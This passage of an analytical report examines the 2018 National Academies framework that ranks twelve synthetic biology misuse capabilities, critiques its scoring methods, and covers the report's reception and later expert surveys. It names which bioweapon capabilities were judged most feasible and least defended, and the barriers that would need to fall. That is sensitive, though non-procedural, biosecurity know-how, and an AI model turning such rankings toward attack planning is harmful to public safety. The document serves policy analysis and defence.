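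The levels are relative, so "moderate" describes a capability's place among the 12. DiEuliis and colleagues write that the exercise did not produce "a series of absolutes". An agency that uses the method to assess a thirteenth capability therefore has to compare the answers for that capability with those for the original 12, some of which will be out of date. The committee described its results as a snapshot in time.

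### Why the committee did not rely on red-teaming

The committee rejected open-ended red-teaming, where participants may imagine any kind of attack, because real cases are scarce, the possible misuses are almost unlimited, and it is hard to draw general conclusions from scenarios alone.

In *Red Teaming the Biological Sciences for Deliberate Threats*, Zhang and Gronvall (2020) argue that red teaming encourages creative thinking and avoids some faults of other threat assessments, such as mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as the analyst does. They also discuss how hard it is to model biological agents realistically at a reasonable cost. Gronvall was a member of the 2018 committee, so their position and the committee's may be closer than they appear.

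The shortage of real cases is a problem for any method of assessing future attacks, including the committee's. It affects the framework less than red-teaming because many of the framework's questions concern legitimate research, where there is plenty of evidence. A biologist can know how often a laboratory procedure fails even if nobody has attempted an attack. There is less evidence for the questions about weapons, so the committee had to rely on informed opinion, as a red team would.

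The number of possible misuses is unlimited, which is a good reason to avoid open-ended exercises, but an organiser can make the number manageable by giving a red team a specific capability, a budget and a deadline. Zhang and Gronvall similarly propose adding analytical tools to the British defence ministry's red-teaming framework to support structured biological exercises. The committee also had to choose a manageable set of misuses before it could rank them, and it admitted in 2017 that its categories were "somewhat arbitrary" and did not cover every application. Its framework helps people assess a misuse only after somebody has thought of it, and a red team may help them think of it.

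The committee's best reason is the difficulty of drawing general conclusions, because its task was to produce a ranking. A scenario combines one attacker, one method, one target and a lot of luck. If a red team invents a successful attack with capability A but not with capability B, A may be more dangerous, or the team may have had more experience with A or given up on B too early. The organisers would need to run many exercises under the same conditions to compare the two fairly.

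However, some conclusions are useful without being general. If an exercise shows that two agencies would each wait for the other to announce an outbreak, officials can correct this without knowing where the scenario ranks.

Red-teaming might also have tested the committee's assumptions about what attackers want. Skilled biologists may expect an attacker to want what they want in their own research, such as a reliable result that others can repeat. The interim report acknowledged a debate over whether attackers could skip testing altogether. A red team that included people from outside the laboratory could examine whether a less careful attacker would see the same obstacles.

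The three reasons therefore support not basing the ranking on scenarios, but they are weaker reasons for leaving red-teaming out of the assessment entirely. A planner could use the framework to choose a few capabilities and give each one to a red team. This would be consistent with the committee's objection, which was to conclusions drawn *solely* from scenarios.

### How the rule for combining factors can change the order

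Suppose analysts score two capabilities from 1 to 5 on each factor, where a higher score always means more concern. A high score for requirements of actors then means an attacker needs very little, and a high score for mitigation means defences are poor.

Capability A scores 5 for usability of the technology, 2 for usability as a weapon, 5 for requirements of actors and 2 for potential for mitigation. Almost anyone could obtain and use the technology, but it would make a poor weapon and the country has good defences. Capability B scores 3, 4, 3 and 3, in the same order. It is harder to achieve than A, but it would make a better weapon and the defences against it are weaker.

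| Rule | Capability A (5, 2, 5, 2) | Capability B (3, 4, 3, 3) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 14 | 13 | A |
| Multiply the scores | 100 | 108 | B |
| Compare the lowest scores | 2 | 3 | B |

The committee did not use numbers like these, but the example shows that two panels could agree on every factor for both capabilities and still disagree about which deserves more concern.

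Each rule contains an assumption about how the factors work together. Addition lets a high score make up for a low one, so A's easy technology compensates for its weakness as a weapon. Multiplication also allows some compensation, but it penalises uneven scores. A has the larger total but the smaller product, because two of its scores are low. Comparing the lowest scores allows no compensation, because it treats a capability as limited by its weakest factor.

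Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest is easier to justify for the first three factors, because an attacker needs all of them. A technology is of little help to an attacker if it is easy to use but cannot produce a weapon, or if it could produce an excellent weapon that nobody is able to make. This is the same idea as the committee's "if-then" relationships. Mitigation works differently, since good medical care may save most victims without making the attack harder to carry out. A sensible scheme might therefore need separate rules for feasibility and mitigation.

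Multiplying the framework's four scores would not give a measure of expected harm, even if the scores were exact. DiEuliis and colleagues write that the framework's elements are consistent with the usual approach to risk, which considers the probability of an event and its consequences. The Department of Homeland Security multiplies these two to calculate expected deaths, but the framework's four factors do not correspond neatly to them. Usability as a weapon includes both the difficulty of production, which affects whether an attack succeeds, and the number of casualties, which is a consequence. Mitigation also combines probability and consequence.

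The factors also overlap. Appendix C covers specialised knowledge and equipment under ease of use, and expertise and the cost of equipment under requirements of actors. The National Academies acknowledge there that some questions can apply to more than one factor. The overlap is harmless in a discussion, where people can notice the repetition, but adding the scores counts the same obstacle twice. In the example, A's two scores of 5 may largely reflect a single fact, that the technology is easy to get and use. If the analysts merge those two factors and use their average, A's total becomes 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 and B's becomes 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so B also ranks first by addition.

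Multiplying the scores also makes the ranking depend on how the levels are numbered. On a scale from 1 to 5, a score of 4 shows more concern than a score of 2, but nobody has established that it shows twice as much. Statisticians call such a scale *ordinal* because its numbers give only an order. The analysts could have labelled the same five levels from 2 to 6. A's scores would then be 6, 3, 6 and 3, with a product of 324, and B's would be 4, 5, 4 and 4, with a product of 320. A would move into first place even though every judgement stayed the same.

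The committee's explanations suggest that it did not apply a single rule, even informally. According to the National Academies summary, it placed two of the three capabilities at the highest level because of the usability of the technology, and the third because its novelty makes mitigation difficult. In these cases the committee emphasised a factor that raised concern. But a single weakness was enough for it to put the spread of altered genes through a human population last, because waiting for generations of reproduction would be impractical.

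This may be consistent, since a fatal flaw should count for more than an inconvenience. The interim report also said that a factor's importance may differ between applications. But the framework gives another panel little guidance on when a weakness is fatal. Two groups could use the same questions and evidence, disagree about whether a weakness is fatal, and produce different rankings.

### Holistic judgement and explicit scoring

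The committee judged each capability *holistically*, considering all the evidence together before deciding on a level of concern. The main alternative is multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for measuring several considerations and combining them in a decision. Cummings and Kuzma, whose scoring scheme the committee reviewed, used it for four synthetic biology products. They note that experts or stakeholders can supply the judgements, which is useful when a product is still in development.

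One argument for explicit scoring is transparency. If a panel publishes its scores, weights and formula, a critic can see which judgement determined the result. A critic who thinks capability B deserves a 4 for mitigation can change that score and find that A and B now each add up to 14. With a holistic ranking, the critic can dispute the panel's reasons but cannot tell how much any one of them would have to change before two capabilities swapped places.

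Explicit rules also make an assessment easier to repeat. An agency that reassessed the 12 capabilities after five years could use the same formula and see which scores had changed. If it relied on a new panel's holistic judgement instead, it could not easily tell whether the order had changed because the technology had advanced or because the new members were more cautious. Explicit rules only partly solve this problem, because a new panel might also use the five-point scale differently.

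How experts give their opinions also matters. Cummings and Kuzma collected scores from each expert separately, while the 2018 committee discussed its judgements in closed meetings. Face-to-face discussion can give a confident speaker too much influence, but it also lets a virologist correct an engineer's misunderstanding before it affects the result. A survey that only averages scores would include the misunderstanding. Cummings and Kuzma's four rounds, one of them a workshop, were a compromise between the two methods.

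Scores can look like measurements when they are not, which is a serious disadvantage. Much of the evidence for this comes from research on the risk matrix, a grid that many organisations use to rank dangers. Users choose one category for an event's likelihood and another for its severity, and the box where the two meet gives the rating.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives artificial and real examples in which such grids rank risks illogically. One example, involving fuel leaks and a US military safety standard, shows *risk inversion*, where the grid ranks a smaller risk above a larger one.

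For example, suppose a grid counts any likelihood below 10% as low and 10% to 50% as medium, and counts 1,000 to 10,000 deaths as high severity. Danger X has a 9% chance of causing 9,000 deaths, which gives 810 expected deaths. Danger Y has an 11% chance of causing 1,100 deaths, which gives 121. Both have high severity, but X has low likelihood and Y has medium likelihood, so the grid ranks Y above X even though X has more than six times as many expected deaths.

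Scoring methods have other problems besides inversion. A 2009 blog post, *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, quotes the risk analyst Cox, who found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. The post also reports an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of all responses on a five-point scale were either 3 or 4.

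If experts used the four factors in that way, most of the scale would go unused. A capability that scored only 3s and 4s would total between 12 and 16, leaving five possible totals for 12 capabilities. Some capabilities would have to tie, and one point from one expert could separate others. A table of totals would look more exact than the committee's verbal ratings but would distinguish no more levels.

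Words do not fully solve the problem either. The same post describes research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people understand verbal descriptions very differently, even with specific guidance on what the terms mean. One committee member might use "moderate" for a danger that needs attention this year, and another for one that can wait. Discussion can reveal such differences within a committee, but it does not help the officials who later read the word in a report.

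The research on risk matrices is only a limited objection to the committee's method. Critics can show that a matrix has reversed two risks because they know, or assume, the true probabilities and severities. The committee had no such figures for the capabilities it assessed, and exact inputs would have required the kind of estimates about attackers that had caused the Department of Homeland Security so much trouble. Without those figures, replacing "moderate" with 3.2 would have made the rating more precise without adding any knowledge.

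The committee was therefore right to avoid a formula for its final ranking, but a planner can still use scores to check a holistic judgement by scoring each factor separately, applying several reasonable rules and seeing which comparisons change. The order of A and B changes so easily that a planner should not base a budget on it. If a third capability, C, scores 5, 4, 5 and 4, it equals or exceeds both of the others on every factor. It therefore comes first by addition, by multiplication and by lowest score, and with any set of positive weights. A planner can rely on that result much more than on the order of A and B, provided that the scores are sound.

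## Which capabilities ranked highest, and why?

The committee gave three of the 12 capabilities its highest level of concern: re-creating known disease-causing viruses, making existing bacteria more dangerous, and using microbes to make harmful substances inside the human body. It ranked human gene drives last. The table shows the full ranking, with names from the summary of the National Academies' final report.

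| Relative concern | Capability | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Re-creating known pathogenic viruses | Building a virus that scientists already know causes disease |
| | Making existing bacteria more dangerous | Altering bacteria so that they do more harm or are harder to treat |
| | Making biochemicals via in situ synthesis | Using microbes to make a harmful substance inside a person's body |
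| Moderate to high | Manufacturing chemicals or biochemicals by exploiting natural metabolic pathways | Using cells to make a harmful substance through chemical steps found in nature |
| | Making existing viruses more dangerous | Altering a known virus so that it does more harm |
| Moderate | Manufacturing chemicals or biochemicals by creating novel metabolic pathways | Using cells to make a harmful substance through chemical steps that people have designed |
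| | Modifying the human microbiome | Disrupting the microbes that normally live on and in people |
| | Modifying the human immune system | Interfering with the body's defences against disease |
| | Modifying the human genome | Changing people's own DNA to harm them |
| Lower | Re-creating known pathogenic bacteria | Building a known disease-causing bacterium |
| | Creating new pathogens | Designing a disease-causing organism unlike any in nature |
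| Minimal | Human gene drives | Spreading a harmful gene through a population by making children more likely to inherit it |

The order within a level probably means nothing, since the summary lists the top three in two different orders. The line between the top two levels may not matter much either. When DiEuliis and colleagues looked back at the ranking in 2024, they described all five capabilities in those levels as high on the list.

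The committee gave a general reason for each level. It thought many kinds of actor could readily get the technology and knowledge needed for the highest-ranked capabilities. The tools for the moderate-to-high group were also available, but biology and a lack of skill would limit their use. The committee called the moderate group "more futuristic" and saw major design and implementation problems in the lower group. These reasons don't fit every capability equally well, and comparing pairs of similar capabilities explains more about the ranking.

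### Viruses and bacteria

Re-creating a known virus is at the highest level, while re-creating a known bacterium is three levels below it. This large gap comes from the difficulty of construction rather than the likely harm, because either would give an attacker an organism already known to cause disease. A bacterium has far more DNA than a virus, and in 2018 researchers still had trouble making and handling DNA on that scale. The committee therefore saw technology, more than knowledge, as the obstacle to re-creating bacteria.

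The order is reversed for altering existing organisms. Making bacteria more dangerous is at the highest level, and making viruses more dangerous is one level lower. Nobody has to build the whole organism, so its size matters less, and the main difficulty is knowing what to change. Changes are more likely to go wrong in viruses. KQED's *Report for Defense Department Ranks Top Threats From Synthetic Biology*, a 2018 news story, quotes the committee's warning that even simple changes to a virus can cause "drastic deficiencies" in its key properties. An attempt to make a virus more dangerous may therefore weaken it.

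A ranking of pathogens would not have shown this reversal, because altering a bacterium could be of the highest concern while building the same bacterium would be of lower concern.

Making existing viruses more dangerous had caused the most public argument of any capability, but the committee ranked it at the second level rather than the top because of the limits of biology and skill. *New report spotlights top synthetic biology threats*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, notes that the ranking covers "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger abilities. Two research groups had started a controversy in 2012 by publishing such work on a virus.

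The two ways of manufacturing chemicals rank differently for a similar reason. A metabolic pathway is the series of chemical steps by which a cell turns one substance into another. The committee ranked making harmful substances through novel pathways a level lower than using natural ones, because somebody has to design a novel pathway first. It was most concerned about very potent substances with simple pathways, because developing them might take only modest resources and a small organisation.

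### Harmful biochemicals made inside the body

The least expected entry at the highest level is in situ ("in place") synthesis, in which microbes would make the harmful substance inside the victim. Denton (2018), in *NASEM Report*, describes the public briefing at which five committee members presented the study. When asked what had surprised the members most, Patrick Boyle of Ginkgo Bioworks named the level of concern about this capability. His surprise suggests that the framework did more than confirm what the members already believed, although it doesn't show that the result was right.

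Denton also reports how the committee rated this capability on each of the four factors:

- usability of the technology: medium-high concern;
- usability as a weapon: medium concern, because of doubts about how well it would work;
- requirements of actors: medium concern, because it would take a lot of expertise;
- potential for mitigation: high concern, because existing defences are poorly suited to it.

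Only one of the four ratings is high. If medium counts as 3, medium-high as 4 and high as 5, the average is 3.75, a little below medium-high. That could still have been the highest average of the 12 capabilities, but a capability could reach the highest level without causing high concern on every factor.

At the October 2018 workshop, according to the National Academies, committee member Kristala Jones Prather attributed the high ranking to the difficulty of mitigating an attack. She said the technology would not be easy to use effectively at that time, but if somebody managed it, doctors might struggle to recognise what was wrong, and investigators would find it hard to trace the attack to its source. Failing to recognise the attack would also weaken other defences, since officials cannot warn people or look for the right treatment until they know that something unusual is happening.

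Another committee member at the workshop pointed out that many of the harmful substances under discussion are easier to make by other means. Gryphon Scientific used this kind of comparison to test whether synthetic biology gives an attacker anything new. Production inside the body seems to offer little advantage if the goal is simply to obtain a harmful substance. The committee's concern makes more sense as a judgement about how unprepared defenders would be.

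This entry is hard to reconcile with the committee's general description of the highest level. The summary describes the technology and knowledge behind all three top capabilities as readily available to a wide array of actors, which fits re-creating viruses much better. Elsewhere, it lists the delivery of biochemicals by a biological agent among manipulations that are "unlikely today" but may become more feasible. According to Denton, the committee also expected high concern in the near future, as scientists learn more about the microbiome, the community of microbes that live on and in the body. A list of the easiest attacks in 2018 would probably have ranked production inside the body lower. But a planner who needs years to improve disease monitoring has good reason to start before the attack becomes easy.

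Modifying the microbiome itself is two levels lower, at moderate, even though the committee listed the same barrier for both capabilities, limited understanding of the microbiome. One likely explanation is that the effects of modifying the microbiome are harder to predict. The effects of a known harmful substance are at least partly understood, whereas disturbing a whole community of microbes could have many different results, including none.

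### Severe harm and practical limits

The committee put creating a new pathogen at the lower level, alongside re-creating known bacteria, even though there might be no vaccine or test for one that spread well. It did so because so little was known about how to design an organism that would survive and cause disease. In a passage quoted by KQED, the committee wrote that "the difficulty increases as the distance from natural pathogens increases."

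Altering an existing virus and creating a new pathogen are two ends of a range. The committee ranked altering a virus as a moderate to high concern and creating a new pathogen lower, but an extensively altered virus could fall somewhere between them. An analyst would need to consider how far the proposed organism is from anything in nature, because its category alone would not determine the level of concern.

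Someone who worries mainly about the worst case could object that the ranking gives too little weight to severity. An attack with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people and one with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100 million both have 100 expected deaths. The committee worked without such figures, and a verbal rating does not distinguish well between "very difficult" and "almost impossible". Its ranking is a reasonable guide to which capabilities needed attention first in 2018, but a government that wants to guard against rare catastrophes might still spend more on new pathogens than their rank suggests.

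Human gene drives ranked last because they would spread so slowly. A gene drive makes a genetic change more likely than usual to pass from parent to child, but it spreads only when people have children. If a generation lasts 25 years, a change that takes four generations to become common would take a century. Denton reports that the committee explained at the briefing that it was more concerned with the present and near future.

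Modifying the human genome directly ranks at the moderate level, two levels above human gene drives, because it would not require waiting for generations of children. The low ranking of gene drives applies only to those in people. Denton points out that gene drives in plants, animals or insects, which the study excluded, could also have significant effects on human health. Many insects breed within weeks, so the committee's main reason for dismissing human gene drives would not apply to them.

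### What could change the ranking

The study's other main product was its list of bottlenecks and barriers. The table below sorts the entries in the National Academies summary into four broad kinds and counts them. Knowledge barriers are gaps in understanding, construction barriers make an organism hard to build, production barriers make a substance hard to manufacture in quantity, and delivery barriers make an agent hard to get to where it would do harm.

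| Capability | Relative concern | Barriers listed | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-creating known viruses | Highest | 1 | Construction |
| Making existing bacteria more dangerous | Highest | 1 | Knowledge |
| Making biochemicals inside the body | Highest | 1 | Knowledge |
| Manufacturing by natural pathways | Moderate to high | 3 | Knowledge, production |
| Making existing viruses more dangerous | Moderate to high | 2 | Knowledge |
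| Manufacturing by novel pathways | Moderate | 4 | Knowledge, production |
| Modifying the microbiome | Moderate | 1 | Knowledge |
| Modifying the immune system | Moderate | 2 | Knowledge, delivery |
| Modifying the human genome | Moderate | 2 | Knowledge, delivery |
| Re-creating known bacteria | Lower | 2 | Construction |
| Creating new pathogens | Lower | 2 | Knowledge |
| Human gene drives | Minimal | None | Not applicable |

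The three capabilities at the highest level each have only one barrier listed. Of the others with any listed, only modifying the microbiome has just one. The number of barriers is a crude measure, because the committee did not estimate their size, and one large gap in knowledge may take longer to close than three small ones. Human gene drives have no barriers listed, presumably because no likely technical advance would shorten a human generation.

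Some capabilities share a barrier, so one discovery could increase concern about more than one of them. Better understanding of the microbiome, for example, would affect both production inside the body and modification of the microbiome. Altering viruses and creating new pathogens also share a knowledge barrier. An agency that assigned each capability to a different analyst could miss these connections or count the same discovery more than once.

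The barriers also differ in how easily an outsider can tell that they have fallen. A construction barrier may fall publicly, when a laboratory reports building something nobody had built before. Knowledge, by contrast, usually accumulates over many papers, and experts may disagree about when there is enough to matter. The committee added that some approaches may let people get past a barrier with less explicit knowledge. For example, a researcher might find a variant that works without understanding why. Analysts who look only for advances in understanding could therefore notice a new capability too late.

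Delivery is probably a more common obstacle than the table suggests. It appears in only two rows, but Hassell of the Defense Department told the 2018 workshop that it affects many agents. DiEuliis explained at the workshop that a large-scale attack would involve several delivery problems, including the need to avoid notice. According to the National Academies, advances in other fields, such as nanotechnology and automation, might reduce these problems. A group that follows only synthetic biology could miss those advances.

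### Why commercial demand matters

The committee marked the developments it thought commercial demand would drive. These developments may remove a barrier even if no attacker works on it. Companies have their own reasons to make biological engineering cheaper and more reliable, and they can spend far more on this than a small hostile group could. They may also sell the result as a product or service, which gives the ability to people who didn't develop it.

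Boyle had seen the effect of this investment in his own work. He told The Michigan Daily, in *Michigan led report details dangers synthetic biology*, that he had synthesised about 10 genes for his entire graduate thesis less than 10 years earlier, while his team at Ginkgo was now designing tens of thousands for synthesis every month. His experience shows how quickly the scale of work can change when there is a market for it. One company's output doesn't show what an attacker could do, though, and Boyle himself linked this experience to hostile actors with large teams and a lot of resources.

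Medical demand has a similar effect. Prather said research on changing the microbiome was very active, especially for treatments, and therefore needed careful monitoring. A government would not want to stop work that may help patients just because the same knowledge could make an attack easier, but it can use the time to improve its defences.

Commercial work is in some ways easier to follow than hostile work. Companies announce products, raise money and apply for approval to sell medicines. But they also protect trade secrets, and workshop participants mentioned that industrial synthetic biology is proprietary. A company may overcome a barrier well before outsiders can read how.

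### What "highest" means

A capability could rank highest without being a likely threat. The committee left intent aside, and it gave production inside the body its top level despite doubts about whether it would work. The ranking also only compares synthetic biology capabilities with one another. Denton notes that comparing them with other types of threat was outside the scope of the study, so a defence planner cannot use the ranking to decide whether a re-created virus deserves more money than a natural pandemic or a conventional weapon.

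The ranking is also limited to 12 capabilities. Imperiale told The Michigan Daily that the committee applied its framework to those that seemed "the most obvious to think about". This was a sensible way to begin, but leaving a misuse off the list doesn't show that it deserves little concern.

The ranking also reflected the state of the field at the time. Boyle expected the framework to outlast the ranking because the committee had designed it to account for the removal of barriers. Pamela Silver, a Harvard synthetic biologist who reviewed the report, was also aware of how fast the field could change. She told KQED that she had recently seen a draft paper by high school students on engineering bacteria.

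Silver worried that people would focus on the top three capabilities and ignore the rest. That would be especially unwise because one discovery could change the order. Planners can reduce this risk by reviewing the barriers for all 12 capabilities and reassessing any whose barriers have weakened, including those the committee rated a low concern in 2018.

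## How was the report received, and what did it change?

News organisations covered the study widely when it came out on 19 June 2018, and most focused on the three capabilities at the highest level of concern. Researchers have since cited it, sometimes inaccurately, and there is little published criticism of it. Its effect on policy is harder to establish, because much of what the government did later may have had other causes.

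### The briefing and the headlines

Much of the coverage justified Pamela Silver's worry that readers would ignore everything below the top three capabilities. Chemistry World listed the three without mentioning any lower level, warned of "a potential threat to humanity", and described the final report as an interim one. Axios' *Top threats from weaponized organisms* (2018) also listed only three, though it explained that the committee assessed relative concern and named the four factors. It broadened the first entry to "known pathogens", which includes bacteria, although the committee had put re-creating known bacteria three levels below re-creating viruses.

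Other reporters described more of the ranking. CIDRAP called the five-level chart the centrepiece of the report and described what was on its second and lowest levels. In the MIT Technology Review story *US military wants to know what synthetic-biology weapons could look like*, Regalado (2018) explained that the committee had "downgraded" some dangers, including entirely new viruses.

The headlines were less careful than the stories. The committee had avoided the word "threat" because it implies intent, but CIDRAP, Axios and KQED all used "top threats". Hale (2018), in *US Military Report Warns Of Terrifying New Bioterrorism Threat*, described modifying the human immune system without mentioning that the committee ranked this two levels below the top. Slashdot put the headline *Urgent Needs To Prepare For Manmade Virus Attacks, Says US Government Report* on an excerpt from a Guardian story.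 Medical Xpress' *Experts warn of synthetic 'bioweapons' danger* (2018) had an alarming title, but in the story Imperiale explained that the timing of new developments would depend on commerce, academic research and other fields.

Gigi Gronvall, a member of the committee, used the word as loosely as the reporters did, telling Regalado that the framework was a way to evaluate "the threat of misuse" and that synthetic biology "does expand the risk". But Regalado also quoted D. Christian Hassell, who had commissioned the study, as saying that synthetic biology was "not a major threat issue at the moment". Hassell thought it worth preparing for because defences such as vaccines can take years to develop. His view is compatible with a ranking that is only relative, but the headlines gave a very different impression.

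The report's timing also caused some confusion, because the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had held Clade X, a pandemic exercise for former and current officials, in May 2018. In the scenario, terrorists combined parts of two viruses, and the result killed 150 million people within a year. Several writers discussed the exercise and the report together, and Avian Flu Diary's *National Academy Of Sciences* (2018) began with the exercise. KQED pointed out that the committee considered combining viruses in this way one of the least concerning possibilities. The organisers had a different purpose from the committee. Tom Inglesby, the centre's director, said they wanted to show that a pandemic can start in different ways and that the country should prepare for all of them. An exercise can test the response to a very severe event without implying that the event is likely.

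### How later papers restate the ranking

*Safety risks and ethical governance of biomedical applications of synthetic biology* (Ou and Guo, 2023) distorts the 2018 report more seriously. It cites the report and keeps its order, but renames the levels and merges two of them.

| Level in the 2018 report | Ou and Guo's version |
|---|---|
| Highest | Imminent concerns |
| Moderate to high | Medium concerns |
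| Moderate | Medium concerns |
| Lower | Long-term concerns |
| Minimal | Minimal level of concern |

"Imminent" and "long-term" describe when a threat will arrive, but the committee had said that nobody could predict precisely when the important developments would come. The change matters most for the threat of making harmful substances inside the body. The committee ranked this threat so high largely because defences were poor, even though it thought such an attack unlikely at the time. Someone who reads that such an attack is imminent will prepare for the wrong thing, or dismiss the whole ranking when no attack comes.

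The committee's own wording may have encouraged the understandable but mistaken description of the top capabilities as "imminent." The summary says they "currently" warrant the most concern and depend on readily available technologies and knowledge.

Ou and Guo also reverse one of the committee's conclusions. They write that the capabilities of synthetic biology "can pose inherent harm", whereas the committee wrote that the field's concepts and tools do not in themselves pose inherent harm. They include the ranking in a discussion of laboratory accidents, although the committee had ranked deliberate misuses. They also mention the top three capabilities while explaining why volunteers in medical trials might be at risk, but a ranking of possible attacks is not evidence of how often trials harm volunteers.

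Other authors mostly cite the study as background. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, for example, mentions it when introducing synthetic biology as one of several frontiers for the field. DiEuliis and colleagues made the most detailed later use of it in their 2024 reassessment.

Denton suggested in 2018 that the report's focus on capabilities instead of technologies might be its most influential part. Pandora Report (2018), the biodefense newsletter whose website carried Denton's article, lost this distinction when it described the study as ranking the threats posed by "genetic engineering technology, like CRISPR".

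### Does a lack of practical skill protect us?

The committee concluded that synthetic biology expands the range of people who could make a biological weapon. Some social scientists had already questioned the reasoning behind such claims.

Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, identified five "myths" in discussions of the threat from synthetic biology and argued that they contain misleading assumptions about both synthetic biology and bioterrorism. The usual argument, as they described it, was that biology was becoming "de-skilled" (it took less training to do), that the genetic sequences of pathogens were online, and that DNA synthesis was getting cheaper. People outside professional laboratories would therefore be able to do advanced work, and some of them might want to cause harm. Amateur biologists and the students who enter iGEM, an international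 synthetic biology competition, had come to symbolise this trend.

The main objection concerns tacit knowledge. An untrained group might have a published method and the money to buy the materials, but if an experiment fails, they may not be able to tell why from the paper. An experienced researcher might recognise the problem from having seen it many times. Cheaper materials let the group try again, but they don't provide that experience. Kathleen Vogel, who studies biological weapons and how governments assess them, had also emphasised practical skill and the conditions in which people acquire it. Sceptics also made the familiar objection that a natural pathogen might serve an attacker just as well.

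*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes an awkward problem for synthetic biologists that became apparent at a workshop. Leading synthetic biologists promote de-skilling, which would make their field a form of engineering that anyone can learn, but security officials dread it because it would give them more reason to fear misuse. There is less reason for fear if the work still depends on tacit knowledge, which makes it difficult for outsiders. The people with the most technical knowledge may also have a professional interest in believing that the work is getting easier. This is a reason for caution about the 2018 ranking, because several committee members build organisms or design tools for a living.

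The committee included the objection about tacit knowledge in its framework, but it had no way to measure how far a lack of practical skill would hold back an attacker. Most evidence about laboratory methods comes from trained people, so a high success rate in published research is weak evidence of what a beginner could do. The committee's statement that the top capabilities depend on knowledge "readily available to a wide array of actors" is therefore open to the sceptics' objection that people can have access to knowledge without being able to use it.

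The committee only partly answered the objection about natural pathogens. It said that existing defence strategies remained relevant and that experience with natural disease was a strong foundation for dealing with engineered threats. But the study did not compare synthetic biology with other kinds of threat, so its ranking cannot show whether an attacker would do better with a natural pathogen.

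In a later commentary, *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology*, Trump, Galaitsi and colleagues (2020) took a position between the two sides. They wrote that independent actors still faced significant barriers to obtaining critical equipment and materials, but that the tools had come to need less money, time and skill, and would continue to need less knowledge. Filippa Lentzos, one of the sceptics of 2014, was among the 17 authors. Her co-authorship shows that a sceptic could accept the general trend, though not that she had changed her mind about the "myths". So the disagreement is mostly about how quickly the barriers are falling and for whom, including, now, whether AI systems can make up for missing skill.

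### Does publishing a ranking help attackers?

A ranking can be useful to an attacker even if it contains no instructions. It might draw attention to an option the attacker had not considered, or show where defences are weak. The committee's reason for ranking production inside the body so high is an example of such information. An attacker could also track the listed barriers to learn when a difficult project was becoming feasible.

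The committee wrote that the misuses it described were "neither comprehensive nor enabling in the level of information and detail provided", and that they included ideas people regularly discuss in open meetings. This is a good answer to the worry that the report would give attackers instructions, but a less complete answer to the worry that it would draw their attention to particular threats, because an official ranking can make one idea stand out from many that are already public. On balance, I think the committee was right to publish, because an attacker who could act on such general descriptions probably knows the field already, while many of the doctors and officials who would have to respond do not.

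The summary names no particular virus, but Regalado, Hale and Axios all named examples when they described the top-ranked capability. The examples were already public, so naming them probably added little danger. Still, anyone who reviews a report for safety should expect journalists to add specific examples to its general categories.

Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, were more cautious. They worked through four attack scenarios with a group of experts and published the criteria for evaluating them, such as the effects on health and the potential for mitigation. They withheld the results as a possible information hazard, meaning information that could help someone cause harm. This gives an attacker less useful information, but it also means that nobody outside the project can check the experts' judgements, or dispute them as they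 can the 2018 committee's ranking.

Lentzos raised a different problem in an interview with Regalado. The US military was already one of the largest funders of synthetic biology, and although its research is defensive, she thought a report that imagined future weapons could make other countries anxious. "You don't want to start a new bioweapons race," she said. Another government might read the list as evidence of what the United States was working on and begin similar research as a precaution. American analysts might then see that research as a reason for the United States to do more. Removing technical detail would not prevent this, because the other government would be reacting to who sponsored the report.

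### What other experts worry about

Sabra and colleagues also asked their experts which biological dangers concerned them most. Like Cummings and Kuzma before them, they used a Delphi process, a method of repeated expert surveys.

The researchers contacted 25 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 13 agreed to take part. The 13 came from government, the military, industry, universities and nongovernmental organisations. The researchers interviewed all of them in February 2024. Twelve then completed two rounds of online surveys, and ten joined online workshops. All 12 survey respondents rated their knowledge of biosecurity as moderate to high, but only seven said the same about synthetic biological weapons.

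One question covered five hypothetical dangers, and the researchers converted the answers into points. More points mean more concern.

| How the danger arises | Natural pathogen | Genetically modified pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Natural outbreak | 54 | Not applicable |
| Unintentional release | 42 | 39 |
| Intentional release | 39 | 31 |

The experts worried most about natural outbreaks and least about the deliberate release of a modified pathogen. They were more concerned about an attack with a natural pathogen, as sceptics of synthetic biology might have expected.

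These results do not contradict the 2018 ranking, because the committee compared only deliberate uses of synthetic biology. The two sets of categories also differ. For example, a re-created copy of a known virus is a product of synthetic biology but may be identical to a natural pathogen, so it is unclear which category it belongs in. The experts could also consider how likely each event was, and natural outbreaks happen regularly, while an attack happens only if someone attempts it.

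Eleven of the same 12 experts thought that synthetic biological weapons would become more relevant than conventional ones within 50 years, and eight of those 11 thought it could happen within ten. Sabra and colleagues report the second figure as 73%, but as a share of all 12 respondents it is 67%. The experts saw easier handling, lower costs, faster development and wider availability as the main scientific trends behind the danger. They therefore accepted much of the argument about de-skilling, although they were less worried about engineered weapons than about natural outbreaks.

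Twelve people from three neighbouring countries are too few to represent expert opinion. Sabra and colleagues acknowledge this and add that, in hindsight, an AI specialist would have been useful. Their definition of agreement is also generous in places. On questions with a scale, which mostly had five points, they counted "weak tendential consensus" when at least 75% of the answers fell within three neighbouring points. If people answered a five-point question at random, an average of 60%, or about seven of the 12 experts, would fall within any chosen three points, and this kind of consensus required nine. A result at that level shows little more than that the experts did not strongly disagree.

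The study is more useful on the weaknesses of legitimate institutions, which the 2018 committee largely did not address. The experts agreed that the most relevant vulnerabilities were a lack of awareness of the risks, insufficient training in biosecurity and poor monitoring of who may enter high-security laboratories. A ranking of what technology makes possible would not include these, but an institution can start to correct all of them without waiting for a scientific advance.

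### What the committee recommended

The 2018 committee made four main recommendations, which the National Academies set out in the summary:

- The Defense Department and its partner agencies should use a framework to assess what synthetic biology makes possible.
- They should continue to explore defences that work against a wide range of chemical and biological dangers.
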